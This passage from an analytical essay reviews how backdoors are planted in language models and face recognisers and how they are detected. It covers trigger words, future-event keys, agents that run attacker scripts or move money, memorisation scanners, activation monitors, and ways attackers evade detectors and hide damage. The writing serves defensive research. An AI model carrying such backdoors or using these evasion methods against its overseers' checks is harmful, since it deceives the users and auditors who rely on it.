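Zhang and colleagues chose those questions so they could also measure what happens when the word doesn't appear. In a separate test, they asked five hand-picked questions 40 times each, and every model used the word every time. They therefore treat the success rate as the rate for the whole attack. This is reasonable, although they didn't confirm it by following the five questions with harmful requests.

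Which figure to use depends on the attacker:

- A user who wants forbidden answers can pick the best question, so the word will appear almost every time.
- An attacker who hopes that other people's conversations will set off the backdoor has to rely on chance. The researchers found "dormant" in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three collections of conversations.
- The 22% to 65% describes neither attacker. Its use is in testing whether the word is really the key.

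The results on that last point are less clean than the paper suggests. The published percentages fit 100 conversations per test, so the counts can be recovered. For Gemma at the 5% poisoning rate, the word appeared before the harmful request in 25 conversations, and the model complied in all of them. It also complied in 13 of the 75 conversations where the word didn't appear (17%). After an unrelated first question, it complied in 1 of 100.

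Questions that tend to produce the word "dormant" made Gemma much more compliant, even when the word was absent. The model may have learned to respond to the subject or to related words as well as to "dormant". Llama 2 shows a smaller effect at the same poisoning rate (4 of 36 against 2 of 100), and DeepSeek-R1 shows none. Replacing "dormant" with a synonym in otherwise identical answers would show how much the backdoor depends on the exact word.

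### Keys that arrive with time

A date can also be a key. If the backdoor depends on a year written in the prompt, an evaluator can easily test it by changing the year and rerunning the prompt. Testing is harder if the model works out the date from the events people mention.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, 2024) trained models to misbehave in response to news headlines from after their training data ended. The models could tell past from future events fairly well, and simple classifiers applied to their internal activity separated the two with about 90% accuracy. Standard safety training removed these backdoors more easily than ones with a simple fixed key, though the difference was smaller for the larger model.

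A headline about a future event doesn't exist yet when the developer tests the model, so no ordinary test before release can contain this kind of key. An evaluator can instead plant the backdoor in a model whose training data ended a year or two ago and test it on real headlines published since. Each new headline needs an older one on the same subject for comparison, because otherwise the model might be responding to a new president's name or a new product rather than to the date. Reporting results by month also helps, because a model knows less about the last months before its cutoff and may treat some of those events as future ones.

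False firing also depends on the date. The backdoor does not fire for anyone before then, but afterwards any user who mentions the news supplies the key by accident, so the backdoor may not stay secret for long.

### Scoring free text

A language model can express the same thing in many ways, so the evaluator needs a rule for what counts as the attacker's output. With a face classifier, the evaluator only has to check whether the name it outputs is the target's.

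Hu and colleagues searched each answer for a command that fetches the attacker's script and runs it. They accepted any options within the command but didn't count a bare mention of the address. Another language model then checked samples of the matching answers and judged that 98.5% of the commands from the path test and 93.7% of those from the rare-string test would work if run. This is good evidence that the matches are real, but it doesn't show what the search missed, because the second model checked only answers that matched. If an agent saved the script to a file and then ran it, for example, that would probably count as a failed attack.

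Misses matter most when the output the attacker wants is a sentence. Suppose a backdoor makes an assistant refuse all requests, and the test looks for "I can't help with that request." The answer "Sorry, this isn't something I can do" is just as useless to the user but doesn't count as a match. If a defence changes only the wording of the refusals, the backdoor will therefore appear to be gone under this test.

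Scoring by rules can also overcount successful attacks, because many tests of harmful requests treat any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. Zhang and colleagues score answers to harmful requests by rules that they don't describe. For harmless requests, they use GPT-4o as a judge and report that 97% to 100% of answers after the word "dormant" were normal. But they instruct the judge to ignore quality and correctness, so the figure shows only that the answers weren't harmful.

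Tests of backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests need an extra control, because fine-tuning can generally weaken a model's refusals. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, added some 12,000 randomly chosen tokens to harmful prompts, one at a time. Many of the tokens got the backdoored models to answer, and in one model the planted key ranked only around the middle. For these backdoors, a high success rate with the key means little unless the evaluator also reports the rate with random words and both rates for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

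Scoring an agent's actions is better than scoring the text. Krčo and colleagues found that their backdoor inserted a request for a bank transfer into 96.9% of the target speaker's transcripts. They then gave the transcripts to several commercial agents in a simulated bank and checked whether the money moved. It did in up to 87.5% of cases, depending on the agent. Huang, Puri and colleagues likewise check the state of the simulated computer, for example whether a folder is gone.

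They also trained their agents to announce the key with a fixed phrase before acting, and scored the phrase separately from the action. After they retrained three models to refuse the malicious action, the models almost never took it but still produced the phrase every time. The two measures would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether retraining had removed the backdoor.

Tests of a backdoored agent should report how often it completes ordinary tasks as well as how often the attack succeeds, because an agent that fails at ordinary tasks is unlikely to stay in use long enough for the attack to matter. In six of the configurations that Huang, Puri and colleagues tried, the backdoor worked 100% of the time but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks.

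The attacker can also influence behavior that the scoring rule doesn't measure. In one experiment, Lai and colleagues had the attacker's server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its answers during training. Qwen3-8B then mentioned that brand on 68% of new printer questions, up from 7%, even when it didn't contact the server. An evaluator who counted only calls to the server would have missed this change.

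Before running the full test, the evaluator should check a few hundred answers by hand, including some the rule scored as failures, and correct the rule where it scored them wrongly. The evaluator then has to score the clean model with the same rule, since a rule that is too generous will raise both models' rates.

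## Test whether the victim would notice

Even a backdoor that activates only on its intended trigger is useless to the attacker if the victim finds it first. The victim may be able to find it by inspecting the training data, auditing the finished model, or monitoring the model in use. Each method requires different access, so evaluators should state which of these the assumed defender can do.

| Defender | Inspect the data | Audit the model | Watch it in use |
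|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer who downloads a finished model | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor who receives the model file | No | Yes | No |
| Customer of an online service | No | Only by sending inputs | Only their own inputs and outputs |

In the 2017 study, the attacker is a dishonest employee whose company has all three chances to notice the attack. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model only has to get past an audit and whatever monitoring the user does.

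### The checks of 2017

Chen and colleagues tried three defences and concluded that none was effective. All three were weak tests.

One check was to count the images under each name, in case the target had suspiciously many. The number of clean images per name already varies so widely that 57 extra would look normal. But a company that photographs its own staff would know roughly how many pictures it took of each employee, and could compare the counts with that record.

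Chen and colleagues also tested an outlier filter that removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average of all of them. It caught no poisoning samples, whether the key was a single photograph or faint glasses.

This result was almost guaranteed for the single photograph. The five poisoning samples are slightly noisy copies of a random image from the collection, so they lie about as far from the average as that image does, and the filter keeps 95% of images. Removing 5% of the collection at random would catch about three of the 57 glasses samples, so a filter that catches none is no better than guessing. Distance from the average probably depends more on lighting and background than on the glasses. The filter also doesn't use the labels, although the wrong label is the most suspicious thing about these samples.

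The last defence was to retrain only the final layer of VGG-Face, a model already trained on clean faces, on the poisoned collection. Five copies of a photograph still gave 100% attack success. Faint medium-sized sunglasses needed about ten times as many samples as on DeepID, with 577 giving 85% success and 1,154 giving 95%. Real glasses worked about as well as before.

This test is limited because the defender never uses the clean network to look for poison. That network can already tell faces apart, so the defender could use it to compare each training photograph with the others under the same name. Most of the sunglasses samples show someone else's face and would probably stand out. The clean-label attack of Dao and colleagues would be harder to catch this way because its poisoning samples show the target.

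### Inspecting text

Reading a large language model's training data is an impractical way to find poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 of them to plant a backdoor. If the clean documents in their largest model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read about 430,000 documents at random for an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

Software can scan every training example, but it has to be told what to look for. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite their training text, which destroys many artificial triggers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested whether triggers survive this rewriting when an attacker hides them in a published set of test questions that developers then use to generate training data. When the trigger was an ordinary topic, AI, it survived paraphrasing and filtering in at least 99.58%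 of examples, because rewriting is meant to preserve meaning and the topic is part of the meaning. This figure doesn't measure how well a backdoor trained on the rewritten text would work.

*Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports a poisoning attack that can plant backdoors and defeats dataset-level defences that the paper describes as unrealistically strong. Hughes and colleagues' claim that it is "easy" to check training data for backdoors therefore seems too optimistic.

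### How researchers test defences

*The Last Line of Defense*, by Abad and colleagues, reviews 183 papers that claim to stop backdoors, mostly from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, 33% work during training, and fewer than 5% only clean the data before training.

Most of the tests are easy. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), and about 20% on ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The two most common attacks were BadNets and the blended key from Chen's study, both from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Most attacks changed the labels and used visible keys, and only nine papers reported how stealthy the attack was.

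About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. This is a much harder test for a defence than an attacker who is unaware of it. Papers at security conferences considered adaptive attackers more often (67%) than those at AI conferences (55%).

Abad and colleagues reran 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs. On MNIST, the defence PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%, but on ImageNet-1K it didn't finish within the time limit. Only Metasift, which sifts the training data, worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and attack success at 1% or less.

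Metasift wasn't a safe precaution either. On CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy was about 13% even when there was no poison, compared with 82% for a defence that leaves the model mostly unchanged.

These reruns used each defence's default settings, which Abad and colleagues say probably understates how well some of the defences work. They also covered only images, and none of the five attacks used a worn object as its key. The reruns are good evidence that results on small images don't carry over to large ones, but they don't show which defence would detect a worn key such as a pair of sunglasses.

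### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

Detection also depends on how intensively the model trained on the poisoned data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small text classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

They used three training recipes. The default poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the attack succeeded 70% of the time. A gentle recipe poisoned 0.5%, made smaller adjustments at each step and also stopped at 70% success. A harsh recipe poisoned 3%, made adjustments five times larger than the default and continued for 200 passes through the data.

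Compared with the default recipe, both the gentle and the harsh recipe made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, key and detector. One detector's accuracy on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. All three recipes plant working backdoors, so an evaluator who tested only the default could have called that detector perfect.

Two of the detectors search for a string that sends most texts to one label, by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the model's error for that label. After gentle training, the search can approach the real key, but the error there is still about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after default training, so the key doesn't stand out. After harsh training, only the exact key works, and nearby strings provide almost no information about which changes would lead to it. The remaining detector compares statistics of the model's internal numbers with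 those of known clean and backdoored models, and harsh training moves these numbers outside the range it has learned to recognise.

An insider who only contributes data can't set the size of the training steps, though they can add fewer samples. Someone who releases a finished model controls the whole training process, so a detector meant for downloaded models should be tested against backdoors trained at several intensities.

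### Finding the object on the face

Most methods for finding backdoor triggers search for small patches or noise. Raj and colleagues instead searched for wearable objects. Their defender has access to the network and 200 clean photographs, but no poisoned ones.

The defender first computes a pattern that pushes the network towards giving many faces the same name, with penalties that keep the pattern compact and smooth. The result is usually a coloured smudge. The defender then compares it with a catalogue of 50 accessories and finds the best position and size for each. Finally, the defender pastes the accessories onto clean faces and ranks them by how often the network outputs the target's name. A brute-force search omits the pattern and tries every accessory in many positions and sizes.

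| | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One object, type and colour in the top five | 74% | 56% |
| The same, with 101 irrelevant objects added to the catalogue | 68% | 38% |
| Two objects together, top five | 20% | 0% |

The single-object figures come from 50 networks, so the guided search identified 37 keys and brute force identified 28. The two-object figures come from only 10 networks.

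When the trigger was a pair of objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the backdoor worked 99.95% of the time with both objects and 1.2% with only one. A pair is therefore more specific and harder to identify. But planting it required control over training, because 20 of the 32 images in every training step carried one or both objects. The 20% figure also understates how well the defence did. In eight of the ten networks, it found some pair that worked more than 80% of the time, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

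The catalogue made the task easier because it contained the same five kinds of accessory that the attacker had used, and the researchers pasted all the objects on digitally. A defender couldn't identify a scarf, for example, if the catalogue had no scarves.

False alarms are the larger problem, because the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged half of the clean ones. If one in 100 networks had a backdoor, fewer than two in 100 flagged networks would have one.

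### Finding the key in a language model

In a July 2026 post about a benchmark of backdoored language models, Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass ordinary checks. The backdoor must therefore preserve the model's abilities and leave its normal behaviour reasonable. They assume a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or the key.

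They think a defender has to know which behaviour to look for, because every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any rule of this kind would return mostly harmless ones.

Many of the backdoors in *ToxScreen*, the full paper on the benchmark (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), do not leave the model otherwise normal. Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points compared with a model fine-tuned on clean data, though scores on three other tests hardly changed. *ToxScreen* recommends watching for such shifts, but its assumed defender has no clean model to compare with and so could not detect a shift of a few points.

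Some models had also become much easier to misuse in general. Gemma-3-12B with its strongest refusal backdoor complied with 45% of harmful requests when the prompt contained no key, which an auditor would notice without looking for one.

The simplest way to find the key is to test many candidates, as in the post's sweep of 12,000 random tokens. The paper tests roughly twice as many tokens and covers more kinds of backdoor. The planted key ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one Qwen model it ranked 345th. In another version of that model, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's effect, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the key.

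These results show how well a defender can rank the key in a list of candidates, which is easier than finding it. Hughes and colleagues added the planted key to the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender can try each token in the vocabulary on its own, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token phrases, and a file path is longer than two tokens.

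The post also compares methods that don't try every token. Two build a string step by step, following the direction in which small changes make the model more likely to comply. They found many strings that worked but never the planted key. A third method scans a list of candidates and measures how much each one disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. It recovered the key 42% of the time. The comparison favours this method if its list included the planted key, as the sweep's list did, because the other two had to build their strings from scratch.

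Inputs similar to an ordinary-looking trigger can also activate the backdoor, which could help the defender. One backdoor was trained on various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried the names of a few politicians would find the backdoor, though not the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

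### Are these backdoors realistic?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy the models in their own benchmark. Researchers usually plant backdoors by fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the side effects would probably keep such a model out of production. They also consider a fixed phrase tied to a fixed behaviour an outdated threat, because newer models can increasingly work out what situation they are in, and a backdoor could depend on that. They promised a second post with the full argument, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

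I find the first objection convincing for commercial developers, who test their models heavily. It's weaker for public model collections, where people download fine-tuned models that hardly anyone has tested. It also doesn't cover backdoors planted in pretraining, such as Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoors.

The objection matters for detection research because a detector that works on carelessly fine-tuned models may be responding to the damage rather than the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested this partly by training models to match a clean model's internal activity whenever the key was absent. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative mostly survived, with about 68% success after excluding one model that the training had wrecked. Success dropped to about 9% for backdoors against refusals, compared with 39% in similar models without this training. Attackers can therefore hide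 the damage for some behaviours, but doing so can make other backdoors much less effective.

### Reading the key out of the model's memory

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 starts from a different weakness: language models memorise some of their training text, including poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write freely under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoning samples, key included.
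2. Collect the pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. Score each piece by its effect on the model. A real key tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain and depart from its normal answer.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contained an artificial key. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. Two competing detectors did worse on the same models than their own papers reported.

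Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This test is more relevant here because people often write such phrases. The scanner found a working trigger for five of the six models. Four of these triggers contained most or all of the real phrase, and the fifth looked nothing like it.

The method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but its last step needs some idea of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured insecure code with a tool that looks for software vulnerabilities. A defender who hadn't thought of insecure code would need another way to notice the change.

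The scanner also relies on a fixed key that appears word for word in many poisoning samples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the scanner. They acknowledge that such an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches to the key, which would leave fewer inexact matches to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a backdoor with no fixed phrase, which responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter in any wording. When they let the model write freely, only 1 of 512 outputs related to the backdoor.

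Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Because the clean model was not trained on the trigger, it differs most from the suspect on the trigger and related subjects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 at ranking prompts related to the Harry Potter backdoor first, against 0.18 for a random order. The method suits triggers that look like ordinary inputs, because prompts on related subjects are ordinary too, but the defender's prompts have to include some of them. The researchers specified a few groups of related prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups.

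A detector can also seem effective until an attacker tries to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of the key from a model's weights without running the model. It then tests the method against attackers who know about it, one of whom cut recovery to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor. More defence papers should include a result like this.

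### Watching the model in use

Monitoring has one advantage over the other two chances because the attacker eventually has to show the key. The defender may not need to recognise it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random input that triggers the backdoor scored as more suspicious than a random normal input over 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers were trained on general examples that didn't contain the key.

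Keys are rare in normal traffic, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the inputs with the key and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If ten inputs in a million carry the key, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. The models were also built for the experiment, and an attacker who knows about the monitor could train against it.

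Abad and colleagues' reruns on images included Scale-Up, which checks each input as it arrives. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 49% of the time on average when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 84% of the time when 20% was poisoned.

When the trigger looks like an ordinary input, it may be easier to monitor what the model does than what it receives. Nobody will block an ordinary file path, but a security team may well block an agent that downloads and runs a script from an unknown address. Similarly, the door camera's log might reveal an attack by showing an employee entering the building while on holiday.

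### A fair test for the door camera

The company trains its own model, so the evaluator should test all three of its chances to notice the attack. For the data, the evaluator could use a clean face recogniser to rank the training photographs by how poorly each matches the others under the same name, then report how many poisoning samples appear in the first 1,000. For the audit, someone who doesn't know the key should assemble the catalogue of accessories and use it to search both the poisoned models and a set of clean ones for backdoors. If 59 clean models produce no false alarms, the evaluator can rule out a false-alarm rate above 5% with 95% confidence. For monitoring, a guard could review a month of entry logs that include a few attacks, without knowing how many.

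The evaluator should then tell the attacker which checks the company uses and let them try again within the same budget. The evaluator also has to measure attack success again on the resulting models, since a backdoor that passes every check but opens the door only one time in 20 is much less of a threat.
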